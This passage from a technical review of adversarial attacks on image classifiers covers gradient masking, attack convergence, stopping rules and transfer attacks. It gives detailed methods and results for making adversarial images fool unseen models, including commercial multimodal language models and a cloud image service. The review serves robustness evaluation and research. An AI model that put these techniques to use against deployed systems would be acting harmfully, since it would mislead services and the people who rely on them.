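| Random input transformations | Noisy loss, last point returned | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | Only 10 iterations | 48% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Steps too small to converge | 77% | 1% |
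| JPEG compression | Attack ignored the compression | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Steps too small, attack stuck in the "reject" answer | 75% | 3% |

They also tested a model trained on adversarial examples, which had a robust accuracy of 48% in a sound test. Ensemble diversity had the same score before the attack on it was repaired, but its score then fell to zero. Nobody could have predicted that drop from the two original scores alone.

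The table isolates the effect of stopping too soon only for ensemble diversity, because most of the repairs changed several things at once. The original JPEG test also had a stopping problem. It used DeepFool, which stops just past the decision boundary, on a copy of the model without the compression, and the resulting changes to the images often failed on the full defence. The repaired attack took the compression into account and kept raising the model's confidence in the wrong answer.

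The table also doesn't show how common such errors are, because Pintor and colleagues chose most of these defences knowing that the original tests were wrong. The checks can also raise doubts without finding a better attack. On six other published models, attacks failed on some images even with no limit on how much they could change them, and Pintor and colleagues called all six evaluations unreliable. For one of these models, Carmon2019, they measured a robust accuracy of 55% to 59% on 100 images. Larger tests by other researchers gave 61% to 62%, so the warning had not led to a substantially lower figure.

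### Does the attack's path predict robustness?

Durgule's August 2026 study looked for signs of robustness in the path that PGD takes. It compared three clothing classifiers, one with ordinary training and two trained on adversarial examples with an epsilon of 0.1 or 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack took 20 steps, each a quarter of epsilon. Durgule used three random starts to measure robust accuracy and one to record the path.

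| Training | Robust accuracy, epsilon 0.1 | Robust accuracy, epsilon 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, epsilon 0.1 | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, epsilon 0.2 | 75.3% | 68.2% |

At every step, Durgule recorded the loss, the cosine similarity between successive gradients and whether the model had made its first mistake. The two adversarially trained models ended with average losses of 0.39 and 0.44, but their robust accuracy differed by 60 points. Durgule concluded from this gap that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness.

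The comparison is weaker than it looks because the published curves come from attacks with an epsilon of 0.1. The two models' robust accuracy differs by only 2 points at that epsilon, so similar curves are expected. The 60-point gap appears only at an epsilon of 0.2.

At the first step, the average gradient similarity was 0.76 for the model trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2, although the two were almost equally robust at the budget used. A steady gradient direction was therefore a poor guide to robustness, at least for this small network and one image set.

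The three models differed most clearly in the step at which they first made a mistake. The ordinary network typically failed after one update, while the model trained at 0.2 classified many images correctly through all 20. But this is hardly a prediction of robust accuracy, since the share of images classified correctly at every step is the robust accuracy for a single start.

The step at which each image is first misclassified is more useful than the loss for deciding when to stop. If some images are first misclassified at steps 18 and 19 of a 20-step attack, the attack needs more steps. Durgule instead took the levelled-off loss as evidence that 20 steps were enough, and did not report a longer run to confirm it.

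### When a flat loss means a blocked gradient

A loss can also stop changing because the attack has no useful gradient to follow, a problem known as gradient masking. Defensive distillation is an extreme case. Pintor and colleagues' convergence indicator D was 0, indicating perfect convergence, for both the original attack on this defence and the sound test of the adversarially trained model. Yet the original attack gave a robust accuracy of 95%, which was 94 points too high.

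Gradients can vanish even in an undefended model. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. They ran 20 steps of PGD on 1,000 correctly classified images. For one ResNet-20, the gradient at the first step was exactly zero on every image, because rounding had made the model's confidence exactly 1. A signed step from a zero gradient doesn't change the image, so more steps would not have helped. Cycle detection would stop such a run at once. As with distillation, the remedy was a loss computed from the logits.

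Masked gradients were common among early defences. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences presented at a major machine-learning conference in 2018, and seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of these completely and the other partially. The causes of the masking included operations without a derivative, randomness, and computations so deep that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control.

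Several results can reveal the problem:

- A single large step works better than many small ones.
- An attack that uses no gradients, or even random guessing, succeeds where PGD fails.
- A larger epsilon doesn't raise the success rate.
- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images.

The test with no limit is useful because the tester knows what result to expect. Carlini and colleagues note that an attacker who may change each pixel by half the brightness range can turn any image into the same plain grey, so no model can do better than guessing. But the absence of these signs doesn't rule out gradient masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs don't cover every case and can't serve as a conclusive test.

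Standard attack software doesn't remove the difficulty either. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) credits AutoAttack with automatic convergence checks, but the checkpoints in its Auto-PGD attack only adjust the step size. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) tested a defence that classifies noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from different layers with an operation called CrossMax. The table starts with PGD, and each later row adds a change to the attack in the row above.

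| Attack | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Optimised on a copy with a simple average instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With EoT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With further adjustments, including a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Plain PGD beat AutoAttack, probably because its many steps made it more robust to the randomness. But on CIFAR-10, most of the improvement came from changing what the attack optimised. CrossMax masked the gradients, and attacks aimed directly at the full defence had trouble converging.

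Errors in an attack can also make a defence look weaker than it is. An earlier version of the same evaluation allowed changes up to ten times the limit, because each stage of the attack measured its changes from the previous stage's result instead of the original photograph. In the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues saved the finished images and checked them with a separate program.

An attack with good gradients can still converge on the wrong goal. Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024), in *PASA*, developed a detector for adversarial images and followed the advice to check convergence. Raising PGD from 40 to 100 iterations made no significant difference to detection. They then designed an attack that also imitated the clean-image features the detector measures, and the detection score fell from 0.98 to 0.69, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. More iterations of the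 original attack were unlikely to find this weakness because its loss ignored the detector.

### Testing the attack on a known weakness

A tester can check an attack more directly by giving it a problem that is known to have a solution. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) does this by modifying the defended model so that every test image has an adversarial example within the allowed set. The tester then runs the original attack on the modified model, and any failure to find an adversarial example must be due to a weakness in the attack.

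One published attack found an adversarial example only 4% of the time. Freezing layers that should have stayed fixed and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 produced a perfect score in one of the evaluations. Zhang and colleagues applied the same test to the original attack on the CrossMax defence, and the attack passed on only 60% of images.

A low score proves that the attack is too weak, regardless of its loss curve. A high score is less conclusive, since some inadequate attacks passed, perhaps because the planted adversarial examples were easier to find than the real model's.

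## Transfer between classifiers: when more iterations hurt and when they help

Two well-known papers seem to give opposite advice about how many iterations to run when an attack has to transfer from a surrogate to another model. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, found that an ordinary iterative attack transferred less and less well as the number of iterations rose from one to ten. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, found that attacks stopped after 20 iterations were far from finished, and that transfer kept improving for hundreds more.

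### From one step to ten

Dong and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs using Inception v3 as the surrogate. They accepted any wrong label and allowed each pixel to change by up to ε = 16 brightness levels. Their plain iterative attack is Kurakin and colleagues' method, which is PGD with signed steps and no random start. They set the step size α to ε/T, where T is the number of iterations, so a one-iteration attack moves each pixel by 16 levels and a ten-iteration attack moves it by 1.6 levels per step. They compared this attack with a version that uses momentum. The table gives the proportion of images that each model misclassified. The two attacks are identical at one iteration, so they share a column.

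| Model | One step | Ten plain steps | Ten steps with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (surrogate) | 72.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Inception v4 | 28.2% | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 26.2% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 25.3% | 16.2% | 35.6% |
| Inception v3, trained to resist attack | 11.3% | 7.5% | 15.1% |

Going from one step to ten plain steps raised the attack's success rate to 100% on the surrogate but lowered it on every other model. On ResNet-152, the success rate fell by more than a third. The decline was gradual as the number of steps increased.

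Dong and colleagues' result supports taking fewer, larger steps rather than stopping a ten-step run early. They ran a separate attack for each number of iterations, each with its own step size. Stopping the ten-step run after three steps would have changed each pixel by at most 4.8 levels instead of 16, and they found that transfer grows steadily with the size of the change.

Other researchers have found the same decline. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Scheduled Step Size and Dual Example*, ran the plain attack on ResNet-18 for one to five iterations. Two iterations fooled the surrogate on every image, but one transferred better than four or five. Zhang, Yao and Wang (2024), in *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, tested the plain attack on 10,000 images with VGG-16 as the surrogate. Its average success rate on the other models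 was 36.1% at ten iterations and 51.6% at its best setting. Ten iterations had become the usual choice after the 2017 paper, so many later comparisons ran the plain attack at a setting where it transfers poorly.

### What momentum changes

The momentum attack keeps a running sum, g, of the gradients at successive images x_t, and each step follows the sign of that sum:

g_{t+1} = μ · g_t + ∇L(x_t) / ‖∇L(x_t)‖₁

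x_{t+1} = x_t + α · sign(g_{t+1})

The term ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values over all pixels. Dividing by it gives every iteration the same overall weight, however steep the loss is. The decay factor μ sets how much of the sum of gradients from earlier iterations is kept. Transfer was best with μ at about 1, which keeps all of it.

Suppose one pixel's scaled gradients over five iterations are 4, 3, −2, 1 and −1. The plain attack moves the pixel up, up, down, up and down. The running sums are 4, 7, 5, 6 and 5, which are all positive, so the momentum attack moves it up five times. With a budget of 16 levels and steps of 3.2 levels, the plain attack brightens the pixel by 3.2 levels and the momentum attack brightens it by 16.

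The number of iterations still matters when an attack uses momentum. In Zhang and colleagues' 2024 tests, which went up to 20 iterations, most of the momentum-based attacks improved at first. One that starts with a momentum sum from a short preliminary run did best at five iterations and then got worse. Another, which steadies each gradient using the gradients at 20 nearby images, was still improving at 20 iterations. Each of its iterations takes about as much computation as 21 plain ones, so the two attacks' iteration counts aren't directly comparable.

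### Overfitting or smaller changes?

Dong and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting. A single large step relies on the loss changing linearly out to 16 levels, which it doesn't, so the image fits even the surrogate poorly. Many small steps follow the surrogate's loss much more closely and can lead the image into a small region where only that model errs. Networks trained on the same photographs learn similar decision boundaries, but each has its own irregularities. Momentum can carry the image past such regions.

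The same paper also mentions the possibility that steadier directions produce larger changes. In the one-pixel example, the momentum attack produced a change five times as large as the plain attack's. The plain attack may therefore transfer badly partly because its steps cancel out and leave much of its budget unused.

Another experiment suggests that overfitting matters more. Dong and colleagues optimised images using the averaged logits of three surrogate models, then tested the images on a fourth model.

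| Model left out | One step | Ten plain steps | Ten steps with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 45.7% | 72.1% | 87.9% |
| Inception v4 | 39.9% | 61.0% | 81.2% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 38.8% | 54.4% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 35.9% | 43.5% | 69.6% |

Ten plain steps now beat one step on every target, by 8 to 26 points, with the same budget and the same rule for the step size. The plain attack's steps presumably still cancelled on many pixels, so it should have lost here too if small changes were the main problem. A pocket that exists in only one of the three surrogates is of little use to this attack. Dong and colleagues compare the surrogates to training data and the image to a model trained on them. In that analogy, using more surrogates is like adding data, a standard remedy for overfitting.

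Using several surrogates didn't always help the plain attack. When Dong and colleagues limited the overall size of the change instead of the change to each pixel, ten steps of the plain attack transferred worse than one to all three models trained to resist attack. But overfitting to the surrogate is still the usual explanation for poor transfer, including in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025).

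### Targeted attacks that stopped at 20

Researchers also used these low iteration counts for targeted attacks, typically 20 or fewer. They concluded that making an unseen model give one chosen wrong label was extremely difficult, and some trained a separate network for each target label instead. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the simple attacks only needed more iterations.

The targeted attacks ran on 1,000 images for up to 300 iterations, with a perturbation budget of 16 levels and a fixed step of 2. Because the step didn't depend on the number of iterations, a longer run continued a shorter one, so the results are relevant to when to stop. All the attacks used momentum, smoothed gradients and random resizing of the image. The table compares the usual cross-entropy loss with a logit loss, which is the negative of the target label's logit.

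| Surrogate and target model | Loss | 20 iterations | 100 iterations | 300 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | Cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
| | Logit | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |
| ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | Cross-entropy | 17.3% | 27.3% | 30.4% |
| | Logit | 24.0% | 55.7% | 62.7% |
| ResNet-50 to Inception v3 | Cross-entropy | 2.4% | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| | Logit | 3.0% | 7.2% | 9.4% |
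| VGG-16 to DenseNet-121 | Cross-entropy | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| | Logit | 3.6% | 11.7% | 13.2% |

When attacks are transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the two losses differ by 2.4 points after 20 iterations and by 30 points after 300. A researcher who stopped at 20 would have had little reason to prefer the logit loss. Running 300 iterations took only about three seconds per image, so stopping early saved very little time.

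Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Logit Margin Matters*, repeated the experiment five times and averaged the results. For the same pair, ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, attacks using the logit loss succeeded on 31.4% of images after 20 iterations, 64.0% after 100 and 71.8% after 300. With cross-entropy, the rates at the same points were 27.0%, 40.2% and 42.7%. They built on Zhao and colleagues' code, so the agreement between the two papers is better evidence against a lucky run than against a fault in the software.

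Stopping too early can also change which loss looks better. Zhao and colleagues tested Po+Trip, an older loss whose gradient grows during the attack. With several surrogates used at once, Po+Trip had an average success rate of 56.8% after 20 iterations, compared with 51.6% for cross-entropy. After 100 iterations, cross-entropy was ahead, with 87.7% to Po+Trip's 84.4%.

More iterations don't help every attack. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and cross-entropy as the loss, successful attacks on DenseNet-121 fell from five in 1,000 images to one with more iterations.

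### Why cross-entropy stalls

Write z_j for the logit of label j, t for the target label and p for the target's probability. The cross-entropy loss for a targeted attack is

L = −log p = −z_t + log Σ_j e^{z_j}

Its derivative with respect to the target's logit is

∂L/∂z_t = −1 + e^{z_t} / Σ_j e^{z_j} = −1 + p

The logit loss is −z_t, so its derivative with respect to z_t is always −1. If only two labels matter, the last column gives the target's lead over the other label.

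| Target probability p | Cross-entropy gradient | Logit-loss gradient | Lead in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | −1 | 2.2 |
| 0.999 | −0.001 | −1 | 6.9 |

Once the surrogate gives the target label a probability of 0.999, the cross-entropy gradient is a thousandth the size of the logit loss's gradient. But another model may need a much larger change to the input before it predicts that label.

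Weng and colleagues tracked the logits of 50 adversarial examples made on ResNet-50. With cross-entropy loss, the margin between the target's logit and those of competing classes rose quickly in the first few iterations and then stayed level, while all these logits fell together. With the logit loss, the margin kept growing.

They showed that dividing every logit by a constant, called the temperature, before computing the probabilities largely fixes cross-entropy's shrinking gradient. If the target leads its only rival by 10 logits, its probability is 0.99995 and the gradient is about −0.00005. A temperature of 5 reduces the lead to 2, so the probability is 0.88 and the gradient is about −0.024, roughly 500 times larger. With this temperature, success from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 after 300 iterations rose from 42.7% to 77.8%, which is higher than with the logit loss. A temperature of 0.5,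 which makes the probability approach 1 even sooner, lowered success to 19.5%.

The shrinking gradient can't be the whole explanation, though, because these attacks take signed steps. The full cross-entropy gradient with respect to the image is

∇L = −(1 − p) · (∇z_t − r)

where r is the average gradient of the other logits, weighted by their probabilities. The factor 1 − p is the same for every pixel, so taking the sign removes it unless rounding has already made it zero. Dividing by ‖∇L‖₁, as in the momentum formula above, removes it as well. The factor would matter in software that adds up the raw gradients, where an early gradient at p = 0.5 could count 500 times as much as a later one at p = 0.999.

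The losses also push the image in different directions, because cross-entropy raises the target's logit and lowers those of its strongest rivals, while the logit loss only raises the target's. Carlini and Wagner's loss also lowers the strongest rival's logit, and its gradient doesn't fade before the target leads by the required margin. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless found that it consistently transferred less well than the logit loss, and that increasing the margin improved transfer up to a point and then made it worse. They suspect that lowering the rivals' logits interferes with raising the target's.

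The temperature results complicate that idea. Cross-entropy at a temperature of 5 still lowers the logits of competing classes, though it spreads the effect over more of them, and it beat the logit loss when ResNet-50 was the surrogate. With VGG-16 as the surrogate it did worse, reaching 7.8% on DenseNet-121 against 13.9% for the logit loss. There is therefore better evidence that changing the loss helps than there is for why it helps.

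### Random resizing as a brake

Random resizing, also called input diversity, varies the surrogate's input between iterations. The software resizes a copy of the image to a random size, pads it to a fixed size, computes the gradient through those operations and applies the update to the unresized image. It may skip the resizing in many iterations, depending on a probability that the attacker sets. The method resembles EoT, but the attacker uses the variety only to improve transfer and doesn't expect anyone to resize the finished image.

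A change that depends on how individual pixels line up with the surrogate's filters may stop working when the image is slightly larger or smaller. Gradients for such a change tend to cancel from one iteration to the next, while those for a pattern that works at many sizes add up. Such a pattern is also more likely to affect another model, because that model processes the image differently.

*Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compared untargeted attacks with and without resizing, using Inception v3 as the surrogate. Both versions fooled the surrogate on every image.

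| Target model | Plain attack | With random resizing |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 31.2% | 53.4% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 21.1% | 43.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 19.3% | 36.9% |

Resizing moves the best stopping point later because the image overfits to the surrogate more slowly. Each iteration also tries only one random size, so a short run covers too few sizes to average out their differences. Zhao and colleagues found that resizing alone gave substantial targeted transfer, while momentum or gradient smoothing alone did little. Momentum steadies the direction of the steps but can't add information missing from the surrogate's gradients.

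Xie and colleagues also measured how far resizing postpones overfitting. They combined it with momentum and gradient smoothing, kept the step size fixed within each run, and continued an untargeted attack beyond the usual ten iterations. Averaged over ten step sizes, success on undefended models was 6.9 points higher at 50 iterations than at ten. On models trained to resist attack, success rose at first and then fell.

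Adding more randomness delayed the fall again. When Xie and colleagues also set a random tenth of the pixels to zero at each iteration, success on the defended models was 15.5 points higher after 200 iterations than after ten, but they used 50 iterations for their main experiments to save time.

As with EoT, this randomness means that neither a repeated image nor a rise in the loss is a reliable signal to stop.

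### Why the two results agree

Dong and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues ran different attacks, and their results are compatible once the differences are set out.

| Experiment | Goal | Loss | Random resizing | Step size | Effect of more iterations on transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, plain | Any wrong label | Cross-entropy | No | ε/T | Falls from 1 to 10 |
| Dong and colleagues, momentum | Any wrong label | Cross-entropy | No | ε/T | Higher at 10 than at 1 |
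| Xie and colleagues | Any wrong label | Cross-entropy | Yes | Fixed | Higher at 50 than at 10 on undefended models |
| Zhao and colleagues, cross-entropy | Chosen label | Cross-entropy | Yes | Fixed | Small gains after 100, from ResNet-50 |
| Zhao and colleagues, logit loss | Chosen label | Logit | Yes | Fixed | Still rising between 100 and 300 |

Even when the rest of the method is the same, the number of iterations an attack needs depends on whether it is targeted. Zhao and colleagues found that untargeted attacks converged quickly while targeted ones needed many more iterations. An untargeted attack only has to push the image out of the region where a model gives the right label, and one large step in a roughly correct direction often does that on several models. A targeted attack has to reach a particular region, whose position differs from model to model.

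The difficulty of a targeted attack depends on the target label, so testing only easy targets can hide the weakness of cross-entropy. Zhao and colleagues ranked the labels by their probability on the original photograph and tested targets of different ranks. With the second-ranked label as the target, which is close to an untargeted attack, cross-entropy succeeded on 89.9% of images and the logit loss on 83.8%. With the last of the 1,000 labels, cross-entropy succeeded on 25.1% and the logit loss on 52.8%.

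Weng and colleagues closely reproduced the logit results in this test but got much lower figures for cross-entropy, including 23.7% for the label ranked 500th. These are hard to reconcile with their own 42.7% for the preset target labels in the main test, so the earlier cross-entropy figures seem more reliable.

Targeted attacks may also need to create a pattern that other models recognise as the target. When Zhao and colleagues removed the limit on how much an image could change, the optimised images began to show features of the target object. An untargeted attack can succeed without creating such a pattern.

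Even a long run can create the pattern in the wrong place for another classifier. In *Everywhere Attack*, Zeng, Cui and colleagues found that models often use different parts of the image to detect the target object. In one example, an attack on VGG-16 concentrated the "marmoset" pattern in the lower part of a flower crown, while ResNet-50's attention for that class was at the lower right of the image. To address this, they divide the image into 16 blocks and, at each iteration, attack nine of them separately as well as the whole image.

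With cross-entropy and VGG-16 as the surrogate, this raised success on ResNet-50 from 0.3% to 16.4%. Both versions ran for 200 iterations. The new one needs much more computation because it takes gradients for ten images at each iteration, but running the old attack for longer probably would not have matched its success rate. In Zhao and colleagues' tests of the same pair of models, the cross-entropy attack had a success rate of 0.4% after 100 iterations and 0.6% after 300.

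### Iteration counts in later work

Later results also depend on the method. *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2024) found that, for many attacks that transform the input, success rose until about 20 or 30 iterations, then rose more slowly or levelled off. *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (2025) found, as in older work, that the plain attack transferred less well with more iterations, this time in models that combine sound and pictures. Momentum delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

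Targeted attacks now commonly use a few hundred iterations. Zeng and colleagues chose 200 for their block attack "to balance speed and convergence". *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested several iteration counts against six commercial models that interpret images and text, using 100 pairs of source and target images for each.

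| Iterations | Average targeted success |
|---|---|
| 100 | 69.5% |
| 300 | 85.5% |
| 400 | 82.5% |
| 500 | 84.5% |

Increasing the iterations from 100 to 300 improved results on all six models. Results fell on all six at 400 but had mostly recovered by 500, where the average was one point below the best. One point is six of the 600 attempts, so this looks more like a plateau than the start of a decline. Stopping at 300 is sensible mainly because the next 200 iterations bring no clear gain.

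Adjusting an attack's settings can improve transfer as much as improving its method. Zhang and colleagues made adversarial images with five attacks on VGG-16 and tested them on Google's image-recognition service, using 100 images per attack. The usual settings, including ten iterations, gave an average success rate of 23.6%. Adjusting the settings added 11.6 percentage points, and their new techniques added another 10.8. They changed other settings besides the iteration count, so only part of the 11.6-point gain comes from stopping at a better point.

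The attacker usually can't find that point by trying several iteration counts on the target. *SoK* (2023), a review of attacks on models whose workings are hidden, notes that more iterations often help but that nobody can know the best number before running the attack.

### Averaging instead of choosing

An attacker can average the images from several iterations instead of picking one. In the earlier two-pixel PGD example, the attack jumped between two points whose average is exactly the best allowed point. The average also always stays within the perturbation budget, because averaging values within a pixel's allowed range gives a value within that range.

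Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, apply this idea to targeted attacks. They run an ordinary attack for 160 iterations and then fine-tune the image for ten more. The fine-tuning strengthens the surrogate's internal features that favour the target label and weakens those that favour the original one. They observe that during fine-tuning the image tends to circle the edge of a flat region, where neighbouring images do about equally well. An average of the images from these iterations should lie nearer the middle, and so be less sensitive to differences between models.

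If I_0 to I_{N−1} are the images after successive fine-tuning steps, the average is

I_avg = (γ^{N−1} · I_0 + γ^{N−2} · I_1 + … + I_{N−1}) / (γ^{N−1} + γ^{N−2} + … + 1)

The published formula leaves out the division, without which the pixel values would be several times too large. With γ = 0, only the last image counts, and with γ = 1 all count equally. Zeng and colleagues use 0.8, which for ten images gives the last one 22% of the weight and the earliest 3%. They also run five warm-up steps before they begin averaging, to keep poor early images out of the result.

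The table gives targeted success with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The attack without fine-tuning ran for 200 iterations.

| Loss | Target model | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuned, last image only | Fine-tuned, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | DenseNet-121 | 44.9% | 60.4% | 66.3% |
| Cross-entropy | VGG-16 | 30.5% | 49.3% | 60.2% |
| Logit | DenseNet-121 | 70.0% | 75.3% | 78.6% |
| Logit | VGG-16 | 61.9% | 64.1% | 69.3% |
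| Logit | Inception v3 | 9.1% | 15.8% | 18.7% |

A few steps of a different kind improved transfer more than the last 40 ordinary iterations did, especially with cross-entropy. The further gain from averaging is harder to judge because the averaged version also estimates feature importance differently, by masking whole patches instead of single pixels and smoothing the result. Some of the 3 to 11 points between the last two columns may come from those changes.

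Zhang and colleagues' 2023 method averages gradients instead of images. It updates two copies of the photograph. The first follows the plain attack, with steps that start small and grow. It therefore collects many gradients close to the original photograph, where Zhang and colleagues believe gradients transfer best. The second moves by the sign of the average of all the gradients collected so far, and becomes the adversarial example.

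This is close to momentum with μ = 1, which also adds up all past gradients, though the two measure them along different paths. The overlap may explain why, in the 2024 paper, using two copies with equal steps raised the plain attack's average success rate from 36.1% to 48.9% but the momentum attack's only from 55.6% to 56.1%.

*Adversarial Example Soups* (2024) averages finished images from separate runs, such as those left over from trying different settings. The method assumes that the images lie in the same region of the loss, since the midpoint between two unrelated solutions could be worse than either. A simple average improved transfer. Choosing which images to include improved it slightly more, but required testing them on a model held out of the optimisation.

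## Why the surrogate model cannot say when to stop

An attacker who can't test images on the target has to judge progress by the surrogate. They could stop the attack once it fools the surrogate, or once the surrogate's loss levels off. *SoK*, a 2023 review by Suya, Suri and colleagues, compared both signals with success on the target after every iteration and found that neither reliably showed when that success was highest.

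### Eleven attacks, scored at every iteration

Suya and colleagues chose 11 attacks with widely different running times from a set of 20. All 20 extend Kurakin and colleagues' plain iterative attack, with additions such as momentum or random resizing. Each chosen attack used four surrogates together (DenseNet-121, Inception v4, ResNet-50 and VGG-16) and could change each pixel by up to 16 brightness levels. They tested the attacks against six other classifiers, two of them trained to resist attack, using 100 ImageNet photographs that all six classified correctly.

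They took 40 iterations as the conventional length for targeted attacks because one of the few papers to test such attacks had used that number. When they ran the attacks on DenseNet-201 for 100 iterations, most kept improving. They then gave every attack 30 minutes per batch of five photographs. The success rate of an attack that combines momentum with random resizing rose from under 20% to nearly 80%. The rate for another, which averages gradients over neighbouring parts of the image as well as over time, rose from about 75% to about 85%.

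Some of this gain probably comes from larger changes to the image rather than better ones. The targeted attacks usually used a step size of 16/40, or 0.4 of a level. If the longer runs kept that step, as the description suggests, no pixel could reach the edge of its range before iteration 40, and pixels whose steps partly cancelled would have needed longer.

After the large rise, the success rate of the momentum and resizing attack fluctuated between 70% and 80% for the rest of the run. The photographs were the same at every iteration, so the rate changed because some images started or stopped fooling the target. An attacker who kept the last image could lose up to ten percentage points compared with the best iteration.

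### Comparing attacks by running time

With equal numbers of iterations, the momentum and resizing attack looked slightly worse than one that only averages gradients over neighbouring parts of the image. But each of its iterations took about half as long, so with equal time it could run about twice as many, and it did better. It also reached nearly 80% in less time than Admix, an attack that mixes parts of other photographs into the input, took to run 40 iterations.

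Suya and colleagues therefore recommend comparing attacks by running time, because an attacker wants the highest success rate possible in the available time, however many iterations that takes. They found a similar reversal among attacks that query the target, where one method led when they counted queries but fell far behind when they counted time.

Running time depends on the hardware and software, though. All the transfer attacks ran in batches of five so that those needing the most memory would fit on the graphics card. This probably understates the speed of lighter attacks, which could have handled larger batches. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also counts gradient computations, which don't depend on the machine. The attacks ranked in much the same order by this count as by running time, so the count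 may be the better measure for comparing results from different laboratories.

### Success and loss on the surrogate

In the *SoK* experiments, success on the surrogates reached 100% almost immediately, while success on the target was still low. Stopping at the first success would have given up most of the gain on the target. Once an image fools every surrogate, further iterations can only make the surrogates' wrong predictions more confident, but that extra confidence raised success on DenseNet-201.

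Waiting for the surrogate loss to level off causes the opposite error, stopping too late. In the targeted attack on DenseNet-201, success on the target stopped rising after roughly 500 to 750 seconds while the surrogate loss continued to fall slightly, so waiting would mostly have wasted time. In an untargeted attack on an Inception v3 trained to resist attack, success peaked at around ten iterations, but the surrogate loss, which an untargeted attack tries to raise, kept rising until the end of the run. Waiting for it to level off would have produced a weaker attack.

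That peak might well have come later with smaller steps. Untargeted attacks normally used steps of 1.6 levels, so a pixel cannot reach the full change of 16 levels before iteration 10. Until then, a larger change can make up for a direction that suits the target less well. After that, the attack can mostly just rearrange a change that is already near its limit.

A stopping rule that uses only the surrogate gives the same stopping point for every target, but the best stopping point can differ between targets. In *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (2021), Xie, Wang and colleagues ran an untargeted attack past the usual ten iterations. Success improved on undefended models, but on models trained to resist attack it rose at first and then fell, so no measurement on the surrogate could have picked the best iteration for both.

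*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) makes the stronger claim that nobody can predict whether a particular adversarial example will fool a target without knowing the target's internal parameters, because the outcome depends on where both models' decision boundaries lie. The claim concerns an attacker who needs certainty, such as someone trying to deceive a model used at an airport. An attacker with many images may only need a rule that works well on average, which this argument doesn't rule out.

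Suya and colleagues recommend running an attack until its success rate levels off, which only makes sense for researchers who can measure success on the target. They also warn against using success or loss on the surrogate to decide when to stop, and this advice is for anyone who can't measure success on the target. They leave open how to predict the iteration with the highest success on the target, and how to choose the best image from a run.

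### A bound on the error of unseen models

Zheng and colleagues offer a theory of why a lower surrogate loss isn't enough. They treat the target as one model drawn from a range of models that the attacker might meet, and define the loss so that a low value means a successful attack. For an altered image x, the average loss on those targets satisfies

R_T(x) ≤ R_S(x) + sharpness + D/c₁ + c₂r + ε_K

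with a probability that the attacker chooses, such as 95%. R_S(x) is the average loss on the K surrogates actually used. The constants c₁ and c₂ come from the proof and have no separate meaning for the attack.

Sharpness measures how much a small further change to the image could weaken the attack on the surrogates:

sharpness = max R_S(x + e) − R_S(x), over all changes e of length at most ρ

Sharpness is low when the image lies in a broad region where the attack works, because moving the image slightly makes little difference. If the region is narrow, a small move can restore the correct answer. Another model's loss resembles a shifted or distorted version of the surrogate's, so an image in a narrow region is less likely to fool that model.

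D measures the gap between the surrogate and target models, but only on images that work well against the surrogates. In the simplest version of the theorem, D is the largest difference between the average loss on the targets and the average loss on the surrogates, over all permitted images with a surrogate loss of at most r. Two models can disagree about many ordinary photographs and still have a small D if the same alterations fool both.

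The last term, ε_K, allows for the chance that the K surrogates are unrepresentative of the wider group they came from. It shrinks as K increases.

### What extra iterations can change

More iterations on the same surrogates lower the first term, R_S(x). They may also lower the gap terms a little, because a smaller surrogate loss allows a smaller r. But even with r close to zero, D still compares the models on images that fool the surrogates almost perfectly, and some of those images may not fool the target. More iterations don't change ε_K.

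Sharpness can rise or fall, since an ordinary attack doesn't control it. The invented values below show how the bound can rise while the surrogate loss falls. They leave out ε_K, which stays the same.

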